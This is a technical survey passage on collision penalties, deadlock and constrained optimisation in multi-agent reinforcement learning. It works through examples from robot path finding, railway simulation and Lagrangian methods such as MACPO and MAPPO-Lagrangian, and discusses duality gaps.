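The acceptable accident rate on a road is far below anything in these grid experiments, and the size of the penalty becomes a problem in itself. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake. Its return is $-r$ if there is an accident, which happens with probability $p$, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Accidents contribute $-pr$ to the expected return. If $pr$ is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score better than a careful one. To deter accidents at rate $p$, the penalty $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$.

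But such a penalty makes returns extremely variable. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. The accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average squared return, and the average return itself is at most $pr+(1-p)$ in size, so

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one accident in a billion episodes as an example of a suitably low rate. At that rate, a penalty of ten billion would make the expected penalty per episode, $pr$, equal to 10, enough to outweigh any gain from overtaking. The standard deviation of the return would be about 316,000, even though the return is between −1 and 1 in almost every episode.

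A milder case shows what this does to learning. Suppose one episode in 1,000 ends in a crash, the penalty is 10,000 and the algorithm updates the policy after every 100 episodes. About nine batches in ten contain no crash, so they give no sign that the policy is dangerous. In a batch with one crash, the penalty lowers the average return by 100, ten times the true expected loss. The resulting huge correction may penalize whatever the car was doing, even if that didn't cause the crash.

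The usual way to reduce noise in this kind of learning is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the normal return, from each observed return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. A baseline also doesn't avoid the need for data, since a learner needs about $1/p$ episodes on average to see one accident. Doubling the penalty to correct the externality between two robots increases the noise, because it quadruples $pr^2$.

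They conclude that the hard safety rules should sit outside the learned part. In their design, the learned policy chooses a target speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. A non-learned planner then looks for a path that fits those choices without coming too close to the predicted path of another vehicle. They tried the design on a merge in which cars from both sides have to cross over, but they used proprietary software and call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The design's safety depends on how well it predicts the other vehicles.

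The variance argument is strongest when a crash is the only warning the learner receives. Ourari and colleagues' 7-metre penalty radius produces a signal long before contact, and therefore much more often. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) scores the driving situation at every step and reports safe policies even with a collision penalty of zero, provided that the car collects no reward after a collision, which is itself a kind of penalty. Such signals make caution easier to learn, but confirming an accident rate of one in a billion by driving would still take billions of episodes.

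### Experiments that vary the penalty

In several experiments, adding or raising a collision penalty reduced collisions. *The One RING* (2024) trained a policy for single indoor robots of many body shapes. The robots already had some reason to avoid collisions, which wasted time, but adding a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free runs from 46.90% to 60.57%. *COLMAR* (2026), in which a team of agents moves around a scene to build a 3D model of it, removed all penalties from its reward. The collision rate rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and the 3D model's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.1%. Because *COLMAR* removed every penalty at once, the effect of the collision penalty alone is unknown.

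Raising the collision penalty does not reliably improve safety. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared penalties of 5 and 10 for hitting fixed pillars with its default penalty. At 5, the robot's clearance and its rate of safe success (reaching the goal without any violation) were indistinguishable from the default. At 10, the collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the benefit varied between training runs that differed only in random seed. In tests with the largest collision radius, only two of ten runs kept a safe success rate above 50%. All 30 runs with the paper's own reward, which adds a distance-based term, stayed above 50%.

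Too large a penalty can make agents stop moving. The multi-robot exploration paper *IMAGINE* (2026) introduced a collision penalty of 3, and its agents learned to stay still. *Sensor to Pixels* (2026) reports the same effect from a penalty for losing contact with a neighbour in a swarm. The swarm gathered when the penalty was 0.5, but no agent moved when it was 1. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians reached their goals most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and both higher and lower values made navigation worse. Designers who report only collision rates would not notice that agents had stopped moving, because agents that all stay still never collide.

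A very large penalty can reduce safety. For a multi-agent baseline without a shield, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) started with a penalty of 100 and kept doubling it until the share of safe runs began to fall. The paper used this procedure for both a line of cars and a simulated chemical plant. In the plant, the penalty reached 25,600, so a single very unsafe run could distort the average score. The decline in safety fits the variance argument, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

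*ROSARL* (2023) tries to replace this trial and error with a calculation. It derives the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The penalty depends on how much control the agent has over its environment and how long it can take to get from one state to another. The agent can estimate the penalty during training from its value estimates. But the derivation is for a single agent. When other agents are also learning, each agent's control changes with the others' policies, so a penalty that was large enough early in training may later be too small. Methods with adjustable multipliers, such as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keep changing the penalty during training, raising it while collisions exceed a set limit.

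## Deadlock and other coordination failures

A team of robots can avoid every collision in an episode and still complete none of its tasks. An oversized collision penalty can cause this by teaching the robots to avoid moving, but robots also get stuck under sensible penalties. Four such failures are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

In a deadlock, agents block one another and none can progress. Suppose two robots enter a corridor one square wide from opposite ends and meet in the middle. If they can reverse, one could back out four squares, let the other through and drive the same four squares again. This adds eight moves to its trip and none to the other robot's, so each does best if the other reverses.

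In endless mutual yielding, the way is free but nobody gets through. Two robots stand on either side of a doorway. Both wait, then both step forward, the simulator cancels the clashing moves, and they start again. Identical software makes this more likely. As He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, learned path finders often give every robot a copy of the same network. Two copies with mirror-image observations choose their actions with the same probabilities. If each robot independently goes with probability $p$ at every step, exactly one goes with probability $2p(1-p)$, so on average the doorway takes

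$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$$

steps to clear. That is two steps at $p=0.5$ but about 50 at $p=0.99$ or $p=0.01$, and with fully deterministic policies it never clears. Since policies usually become less random as training goes on, a tie that the robots once broke quickly can become permanent.

Robots can also follow incompatible conventions, like the two fleets at the crossing that give way to opposite sides. In an aisle two squares wide, a northbound robot that keeps right and a southbound robot that keeps left both use the eastern lane, so they meet head-on. Testing each robot only with others that share its convention would not reveal the problem.

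The remaining failure, relative overgeneralisation, happens during learning. Agents learn to avoid their part in a good joint action because it scores badly when their partners don't do theirs. Suppose two robots can lift a crate only if both try at the same step. A joint lift earns 10, and a robot that tries alone loses 2. Robots that start out acting at random may learn never to try, even though lifting together is best.

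### Why random partners teach agents to stay away

If the partner attempts the lift with probability $q$, a robot that attempts it earns $10q-2(1-q)$ on average, and a robot that stays out earns 0. Attempting pays only if

$$10q-2(1-q)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{6}$$

If a lone attempt costs 4, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29%.

This calculation assumes that a robot that stays out loses nothing when its partner tries alone. In most cooperative experiments the team shares one reward, so it does lose. Staying out then earns $-2q$, and the thresholds fall to 1/7 and 2/9. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, derive the general condition for a team that shares a reward $r$ for success and a penalty $c$ for a lone attempt. If we ignore later rewards, attempting pays when

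$$rq>c(1-2q)$$

Once the partner attempts more than half the time, the right-hand side is negative, so no penalty can make staying out the better choice. With individual rewards, a large enough penalty can still do so.

Early in training, partners try to lift far less often than that. A robot that chooses at random among six actions (four moves, waiting and lifting) tries to lift in one step out of six, and only if it is next to the crate. With a loss of 4, trying to lift therefore looks bad on average, even under a shared reward. Both robots then try less often, which makes trying look even worse. Experiments commonly reduce the share of random actions to 5% as training proceeds. If neither robot prefers to lift by then, each tries it in less than 1% of steps, and even two robots that stay beside the crate try together only about once in 14,000 steps.

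Many methods add to the problem by how they store what they have learned. Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the value of a joint action by adding up one score per agent. QMIX, a widely used successor, combines the scores more flexibly, but a higher score for one agent can never lower the team's estimate. Both designs let each agent choose its own highest-scoring action independently. But a sum of separate scores cannot represent the lifting task, for the same reason that separate costs could not represent the collision at the crossing.

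The resulting error in estimated value can be large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX on a two-agent game with three actions each. The best joint action earns 8, joint actions in which only one agent plays its part earn −12, and all others earn 0. QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76 and learned to choose a joint action that earns 0. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar game, with 3 in place of 8 and −6 in place of −12. An agent in this game does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than 40% of the time, but a partner choosing at random among three actions does so only a third of the time.

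### Predators and prey

Researchers test remedies for relative overgeneralisation mostly in hunting games on a grid. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) used a 10×10 grid with eight agents and eight prey, where each agent saw only the 5×5 squares around it. If two agents next to the same prey chose "catch" in the same step, the team received a reward of 10. An agent that tried alone incurred a penalty, which was set between 0 and 2. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as the paper's own method, but it became less reliable as the penalty rose and failed completely from 1.5 upwards. QMIX also failed at a penalty of 2.

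Their method adds a score for the joint action of each connected pair of agents to the individual scores:

$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(a_i)+\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $E$ is the set of connected pairs and $|E|$ is its size. Unlike individual scores, a pair score can be high for "both catch" and low for "one catches". With all 28 pairs connected, every training run solved the task at a penalty of 2. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the agents only in a line, ring or star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. They suggest that in the failed runs, the lucky early catches happened between agents that weren't connected, so no pair score recorded the value of those catches.

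The better value model requires the agents to exchange messages at every step to find the best joint action. In a second experiment, those messages also let the agents use information that only one of them could see. A single agent could catch prey, but a coin toss at each step decided whether a catch earned or lost 1, and agents could see the result only near one corner of the grid. Methods without communication had to herd the prey into that corner. With Böhmer and colleagues' method, one agent could watch the corner while the others hunted elsewhere.

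Gupta and colleagues used a harder coordination task, in which eight predators hunted three prey on a 10×10 grid and at least three predators had to attempt each capture together. A capture earned a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two predators incurred a penalty between 0.004 and 0.016. VDN still worked with a penalty of 0.004 but failed at 0.008, less than 1% of the reward. Such a small penalty probably matters because three predators acting at random rarely surround the same prey and attack in the same step. Failed attempts also don't end the episode, so the team can accumulate many penalties before its first capture.

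Their remedy, UneVEn, trains agents on the real task and, at the same time, on randomly varied versions with other rewards and penalties. The agents soon solve the versions with mild penalties. Exploring with those solutions produces more joint attempts, which makes slightly harder versions learnable, and eventually the real task. UneVEn solved the task at all four penalties. Policies trained at a penalty of 0.004 also worked in tests with a penalty of 1, where they made about 1.2 failed attempts per episode. The designer has to tell the algorithm which events the reward depends on and how much each counts, which is easy in a simulated hunt but may be hard elsewhere.

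Zhang and colleagues changed only how agents explore. Each agent has an extra network that estimates the best return an action can lead to. This estimate rises when an outcome is better than expected and barely falls when one is worse. When exploring, the agent favours actions with high estimates over purely random ones. In a hunt where two predators had to attack together to earn a reward of 10, the method worked whether the penalty for attacking alone was 2 or 4. Agents trained with ordinary QMIX learned to do nothing. At a penalty of 4, neither adding noise to QMIX's scores nor adding a curiosity reward helped.

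| Experiment | Predators needed per capture | Reward | Penalties for a failed attempt | Smallest penalty at which VDN failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmer and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 (15% of the reward) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 0.004 to 0.016 | 0.008 (0.8%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 2 and 4 | 4 (40%) |

VDN solved the 2025 hunt at a penalty of 2 but failed the 2020 hunt at 1.5, even though the reward and the number of predators needed per capture were the same. The tolerable penalty evidently depends on details such as how long the agents explore, so the simple thresholds are more useful for explaining the failure than for predicting the penalty at which it starts.

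### From hunting to merging

The hunters in these hunts are penalized for failed cooperation, not collisions. They also succeed by doing the same thing at once, whereas at a doorway one robot has to go and the other has to wait. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about how large a collision penalty should be.

An unreliable partner can make a good action look bad, and this may carry over to collision avoidance. Suppose a car on a slip road gains 1 by merging if the driver behind makes room, loses 5 in a crash if the driver doesn't, and gets 0 for staying put. On average, merging is better than staying put only if the other driver makes room more than five times in six. If the other cars in training make room at random half the time, the merging car will learn to stop at the end of the slip road. The other cars then get little practice in making room, and the habit of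 stopping can persist even though both sides would gain from a smooth merge. None of the hunting experiments tests this, but it follows from the same arithmetic.

Gupta and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence from battles in the video game StarCraft II, where they penalised the team for damage to its own units. VDN and QMIX won almost every battle on the maps tested when the team's own losses counted half as much as the enemy's, but failed on many maps when both sides' losses counted equally. A penalty for harm can therefore make a task much harder to learn, although the harm here came from opponents, not from teammates getting in the way.

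Optimistic exploration needs more care at a doorway than in a hunt. The best result of Go is that the other robot waits, so both robots give Go a high best-case estimate and try it more often. Zhu and colleagues describe several older methods that ignore disappointing outcomes or learn from them more slowly. This helps when a disappointment comes only from a partner's random exploration, but it would also discount real crashes. The 2025 method is safer in this respect because it uses the optimistic estimates only to explore, and the policy it finally runs still learns from failures. However, it could cause more crashes during training.

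Optimism also doesn't determine which robot goes first. Even with a perfect value model, the crossing's two good joint actions would have equal values, so the robots still need a way to break the tie.

### Blocking and giving way

SYLPH, a path-finding system by He and colleagues, is designed mainly to break ties. A robot's reward drops by 0.3 for each move or each step it waits away from its goal, by 2 for a collision, and by 1 for every robot it blocks. A robot blocks another if it occupies a square that cuts the other off from its goal or makes the other's shortest route much longer.

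The blocking penalty helps most with robots that have already arrived. A robot parked on its goal normally receives no penalty. But if the goal is in a corridor and three other robots need to pass, the penalty is 3 per step for staying there and only 0.3 for moving away. The blocking penalty is less useful in a head-on deadlock. Each robot blocks the other, so both receive a penalty of 1, and neither has more reason than the other to reverse. A safety filter that stops both robots, or training that blames both equally, doesn't break the tie either.

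SYLPH breaks it by letting robots differ in how much they care about one another's rewards:

1. The system plans each robot's shortest route as if the others weren't there. It then pairs each robot with the one whose route conflicts most with its own. Squares that both would cross in the same direction don't count, and nearby conflicts count more than distant ones.
2. Each robot chooses an angle $Z$ from five levels between 0° and 45°, which sets how much its partner's reward counts. The other robots can see this choice.
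3. The robot learns its moves from a mixture of its own reward $R_i$ and its partner's reward $R_p$:

$$\cos Z\cdot R_i+\sin Z\cdot R_p$$

4. If two robots' moves clash, both stay where they are, and only the robot with the larger angle pays the collision penalty.

At an angle of 0°, only a robot's own reward counts, and at 45° its own and its partner's rewards count equally. The angle also acts as a priority, because the more altruistic robot has more reason to give way. The algorithm trains the choice of angle on the sum of the two robots' rewards, so a robot can learn to accept a loss that spares its partner a larger one.

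He and colleagues first tested two robots that had to swap ends of a narrow corridor. In 80% of the maps, the corridor had two recesses where a robot could pull in, and the rest were I-shaped. SYLPH brought both robots to their goals, while a modified version of PRIMAL averaged about 1.7 arrivals out of 2. They attribute this to PRIMAL always succeeding on maps with recesses but getting only one robot through on the I-shaped maps. That would give an average of 1.8, so it can't fully explain the result.

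They then added SYLPH's parts one at a time for eight robots on larger maps. In mazes, their measure of blocking fell from 27.2 for the modified PRIMAL to 14.5 with a new network architecture, 1.7 with the social component and 0.5 with the tie-breaking rule. Average arrivals rose from 7.38 to 7.98 out of 8. On random maps, where robots can usually find a way round, arrivals were already at 7.92 and rose to almost 8. The experiment is good evidence for the social component and the tie-breaking rule, but it does not test the blocking penalty, which He and colleagues never varied.

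The SYLPH experiments tested whether the robots' angles merely need to differ. When each robot drew a new random angle at every step, training did not converge. Random angles that stayed fixed for a whole episode worked better, but still significantly worse than learned ones. In a corridor it matters which robot gives way, since one may be two squares from a recess and the other ten. SYLPH can take this into account only because it has the map and every robot's position and goal, while many learned path finders rely on a small window.

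### Trains that cannot reverse

In Flatland, a railway simulator developed by the Swiss Federal Railways, trains cannot back up. If two trains enter a single track from opposite directions, they get stuck and block it for the rest of the episode. The mistake happens at the last junction, possibly many steps before the trains meet.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, gave all trains the same reward, without trying to work out which train had caused a deadlock. With $N$ trains, each arrival adds $5/N$ and each new deadlock subtracts $2.5/N$. Two trains that block each other also lose two arrivals, worth $10/N$ together, so the deadlock penalty is only a fifth of the total loss. The penalty's main benefit may be that it applies as soon as the deadlock forms, while the missing arrivals affect the reward only later.

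Deadlock penalties can also discourage trains from departing. After the first phase of training, with 50 trains, only 79.0% had departed and 70.0% had arrived. In the second phase, Jiang and colleagues added a reward for departing and dropped the simulator's general penalty for lateness. Departures rose to 99.2% and arrivals to 86.2%. Among trains that departed, however, the share that arrived fell slightly, from about 89% to 87%. Almost the entire gain in arrivals therefore came from more departures rather than better conflict resolution. The second phase also added more training, so the departure reward may not explain all of the improvement.

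A curriculum helped with larger networks. With 80 trains, the policy trained on 50 brought only about half to their destinations. Further training with 80 trains raised arrivals to between 63% and 74%, depending on the map. Arrivals still fell as traffic grew, from 94.3% with seven trains to 39.3% with 425. Deadlocks were only part of the cause, since trains in Flatland also break down at random.

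The trains also shared information. Each train's network received a description of the tracks ahead and the traffic on them, and further layers combined these descriptions across all trains before choosing each train's action. The input also included each train's number, which lets identical networks treat two trains differently. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the communication or the numbers contributed.

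Both path-finding systems did worse than the best conventional planners. The train system scored 125.3 on the tests from the 2021 Flatland competition, far above the previous best learning method's 27.9, but the winning conventional planner scored 141.0. That planner brought 88.0% of trains to their destinations, while the learned system brought 66.4%. SYLPH beat the other learned path finders it was compared with but did not match LNS2, a planner that starts with colliding routes and replans small groups of robots until no conflicts remain. On mazes with 32 robots, LNS2 took about 0.03 seconds and SYLPH took 5.9, although LNS2 ran in C++ and SYLPH in Python, which is slower. If one computer knows the whole map and commands every robot, a conventional planner is the better protection against deadlock. The case for learned coordination is stronger where no such computer exists, but it is weakened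 by the fact that SYLPH itself needs every robot's position and goal.

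## Cost limits for each agent and for the team

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with costs and cost limits added. If $C_i(s,a)$ is the cost to robot $i$ when the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$, an individual constraint is

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i$$

where $\pi$ stands for all the robots' policies together and $d_i$ is robot $i$'s limit. A shared constraint has the same form, with one cost $C$ and one limit $d$ for the whole team. Either way, whether the limit holds depends on everyone's policy.

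The same numerical limit can allow more collisions when it applies to each agent than when it applies to the whole team. Suppose each of ten robots may be in up to 0.01 collisions per episode. Each collision counts against two robots, so the team can have up to 0.05 collisions per episode, five times as many as under a shared limit of 0.01. But a shared limit would allow one fragile robot to be in every collision.

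*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used shared limits, with costs that depended on the joint action. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) instead gave each agent its own limits and introduced two algorithms that later papers still use for comparison. It also simplified each agent's cost to $C_i(s,a_i)$, which depends only on the state and that agent's own action.

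### A cost on one's own action

At the crossing, this simpler cost can't register a collision when it happens. The state before the move is the same whether the southern robot goes or waits, so the western robot's cost for Go must be the same too. The cost can only penalize a risky move whether or not it causes a collision, or penalize each robot one step late if the next state shows two robots in one square.

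Gu and colleagues defend the simpler form as realistic. They argue that a car that runs a red light may harm nobody at once, but the traffic it disrupts can soon cause hazards that appear in later states. This argument works for any collision that can be detected from the state. On many grids, however, the simulator cancels clashing moves, so the state after a collision is identical to the state after both robots wait. A swap can't be detected either unless the state includes the robots' previous squares. The designer can fix both problems by adding a collision flag to the state.

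### Letting the price adjust

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For a shared limit, the policies maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The robots run their current policies, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
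2. It updates the policies as if the reward were the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. It changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost, $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ sets the speed.

With a limit of 0.05 collisions per episode, a measured rate of 0.25 and $\eta=0.5$, the multiplier rises by 0.1. If the rate later drops to 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.02. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it.

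### Agents that update in turn

Both of Gu and colleagues' algorithms update the agents one at a time in random order. To see why this helps, suppose the two robots at the crossing share a reward of 1 if exactly one goes, −5 if both go and 0 if neither does. If each currently goes 10% of the time, Go is worth $0.9-0.5=0.4$ on average to either robot, and Wait is worth 0.1. If both update at once, both go more often. But if the western robot updates first and now goes 20% of the time, Go is worth $0.8-1.0=-0.2$ to the southern robot and Wait is worth 0.2, so the southern robot learns to wait.

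MAPPO-Lagrangian updates the agents in this order and penalises cost with the multiplier $\lambda$. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning method that limits how far one update can shift the probability of an action. At each agent's turn, the algorithm estimates how much better each action was for the team than the policy's average, given the updates already made. It then subtracts $\lambda$ times the action's effect on the agent's own cost, uses the result in a PPO update and adjusts $\lambda$.

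MACPO, short for multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, treats the limit as a constraint on each update:

1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest estimated team reward among those that stay close to its old policy and keep its own estimated cost within the limit.
2. Because that problem is too hard to solve exactly, MACPO uses straight-line approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies.
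3. It tries the resulting step and shortens it if necessary.
4. If no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

According to *SafeDiSTL*, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both use multipliers, but MACPO solves for them again at every update, while MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps a running value from one update to the next. MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computation because it avoids a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

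Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of MACPO never lowers the team's return and keeps every agent within its limits at every iteration. Updating the agents in sequence doesn't by itself ensure the limits are met, because each agent estimates its cost from the other agents' old policies. Suppose both robots go 20% of the time, which gives a 4% collision rate, and the limit is 5%. Each calculates that it can go 25% of the time, since $0.25\times 0.20=0.05$, but if both do, the rate is 6.25%. The idealised algorithm prevents this by reducing each agent's allowance according to how far earlier agents' policies have changed. The practical version omits this reduction and relies on small steps, so it can exceed the limit in this way even when its cost estimates are accurate.

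### Tests in 2021 and since

Gu and colleagues tested the algorithms on nine locomotion tasks and on a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole, with five training runs each. They published the results as curves rather than tables. Both algorithms started from unsafe policies and brought costs to about zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and neither earned more than HAPPO, a similar method that ignores costs. These results provide little evidence about collisions between agents, because the agents controlled different joints of the same machine and had to keep it out of unsafe areas.

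In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) reran both algorithms alongside their own, with three training runs for each and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the first four tasks, the agents again share control of one running robot, which has a speed limit. In the MultiGoal tasks, separate four-legged robots navigate the same space, which is much closer to collision avoidance. Each table cell gives the final return and then the final cost.

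| Task | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO | HAPPO (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 657 / 0.5 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,018 / 15.2 | 2,878 / 532 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 1,159 / 25.3 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 | 3,249 / 740 |
| Ant, 2 agents | 378 / 0.5 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,330 / 13.8 | 2,041 / 428 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 459 / 1.5 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11.3 | 1,966 / 445 |
| MultiGoal 1 | −0.12 / 76 | 1.93 / 56 | 2.59 / 79 | 8.84 / 47 |
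| MultiGoal 2 | −0.07 / 59 | 1.17 / 76 | 1.11 / 71 | 3.72 / 87 |

Costs mostly stayed within the limits when the agents shared a body, but every method far exceeded the limit when the agents were separate robots. On MultiGoal 1, the method that ignores costs had the lowest average cost, although results varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. No method incurred any cost on an easier MultiGoal task, so that task doesn't test safety.

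Co2PO adds communication to the Lagrangian method. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a message to a shared blackboard, which the others can read before they act. The message contains its situation, its intention and a signal about yielding. On the four shared-body tasks, Co2PO's best return within the cost limit was about 7% above MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Without the blackboard, its best return on the two-agent HalfCheetah fell from 2,054 to 1,907, close to MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904, which suggests that communication produced the gain. However, Co2PO was more dangerous during training. Its average cost peaked at 126 to 154 on the four tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4.

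MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier may hardly adjust at all, so users of the official code may in effect be running a fixed penalty without realising it. The code sets the multiplier's learning rate to $10^{-7}$, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. Under the simple update rule above, an excess cost of 25 would have to persist for 400,000 updates to raise the multiplier by 1. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the algorithm with avoiding sensitivity to the starting multiplier, but Zhang and colleagues found that starting at 1 led to frequent violations, while starting at 5 led to safe agents that performed their tasks badly. With a learning rate of 0.003, the multiplier did change, but training became unstable.

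### The gap at the crossing

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier can fail when the agents choose independently. Suppose the robots at the crossing go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, each must go at least half the time, and the designer wants as few collisions as possible:

$$\min\ pq\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\ge\tfrac12,\ q\ge\tfrac12$$

The best independent policies are two fair coins, with a collision rate of 1/4. The Lagrangian method puts prices $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on going too rarely:

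$$L=pq+\lambda_1\big(\tfrac12-p\big)+\lambda_2\big(\tfrac12-q\big)$$

For any nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the minimum of $L$ is a lower bound on the true optimum, because policies that meet both requirements make the added terms zero or negative. $L$ is always lowest at a corner, where each robot either always goes or never does. If only the western robot goes, $L=(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)/2$, and if only the southern one goes, $L=(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/2$. One of these is always zero or less, so no multipliers give a bound above 0, and the duality gap is the full 1/4.

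A central controller has no such gap, because it can toss one coin for both robots and reach the bound of 0. A single agent can randomize over its options in the same way, so under mild conditions the best Lagrangian bound equals the true optimum, a property called strong duality.

In training, the gap appears as oscillation. If the western robot always crosses and the southern one never does, the penalty for the southern robot not crossing rises until the two switch roles. Then the penalty for the western robot not crossing rises. Averaged over training, each robot may cross half the time with no collisions, but no single pair of policies in the sequence achieves this. If the designer keeps the last pair, one robot never crosses. If the designer instead averages each robot's probabilities, each crosses independently half the time, and they collide 25% of the time.

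Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show where the general problem comes from. They describe a policy by how often it produces each combination of state and joint action. For a single agent, the reward and all the constraints are linear in these frequencies, so standard linear programming solves the problem. Independent agents must also satisfy a quadratic condition. At the crossing, it is

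$$P(\text{both go})=P(\text{west goes})\times P(\text{south goes})$$

The traffic-light solution violates it, because the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1/4. No fast algorithm is known for problems of this kind in general, although there are fast algorithms for the simpler cases of a single agent with limits and a team without them.

In their example, the gap is 3/4. A gap exists exactly when every optimal policy for a central controller requires the agents' choices to be correlated, so designers can use this condition to test for one. More training may not eliminate constraint violations, because Chen and colleagues' bound on them includes a term equal to twice the gap, however long the algorithm runs.

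They also propose an algorithm without multipliers, but it has a different gap because each agent judges its own action separately. That gap disappears only when the value of a joint action factorises in a particular way. In one of their constructed examples, the multiplier method always breaks the limit while the one without multipliers finds the optimum, and in another the opposite happens.

### Potential games with a limit

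Agents with different goals can have the same problem. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) studies games that have a single function, called the potential, for all agents. Whenever one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's return. Some models of road congestion have this property, as do all games with a shared reward.

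Their counterexample has two agents, who each choose action 1 or 2. The shared reward is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2 and 2 otherwise. Only the pair (2, 2) has a cost, of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. Under the best independent policies, each agent chooses action 2 about 71% of the time, which just meets the limit and gives an expected reward of 3.09. The Lagrangian bound is 3.5, at a multiplier of 1. With that multiplier, (1, 1) and (2, 2) score the same, because the penalty for (2, 2) cancels its extra reward of 1. A learner may therefore settle on (2, 2), whose cost is twice the limit.

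Alatur and colleagues avoid multipliers on the joint problem by letting agents change one at a time:

1. The team starts from policies that already satisfy the limit.
2. Each agent calculates its best policy within the limit while the others stay fixed. This is a single-agent constrained problem, for which strong duality holds.
3. The agent with the most to gain switches, and the process repeats until nobody can gain more than a small amount.

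Every intermediate policy is feasible, unlike in the practical version of MACPO, but the final one may not be the best. If both agents in the example start with action 1, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay at a reward of 3. The method also needs a safe starting policy and a lot of data. If the agents must learn the environment while exploring safely, the bound on the number of samples grows with the tenth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 1,024.

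### Why other papers find no gap

Several papers prove strong duality for multi-agent problems. Their results are mostly consistent once we account for whether the agents may randomise jointly. In the example of Alatur and colleagues, the agents can flip one shared fair coin to choose between (1, 1) and (2, 2). This gives an average reward of 3.5 at an average cost of 0.5, which eliminates the duality gap.

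*Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) proves that there is no gap for correlated equilibria, in which the agents follow recommendations drawn from a common source, like drivers at a traffic light. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) had already combined such recommendations from a referee with a separate multiplier for each agent.

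The strong duality theorem in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) can't be right as stated for independent policies. It covers teams whose members randomise independently, with no common randomness, but a crossing that the robots meet only once satisfies its conditions and has a duality gap of 1/4. The proof relies on a minimax theorem and on the set of independent policies being convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Such theorems also restrict how the Lagrangian can vary between those members. The crossing violates that restriction, because the collision probability is 0 at both "only west goes" and "only south goes" but 1/4 halfway between them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) builds a learning method on the same theorem.

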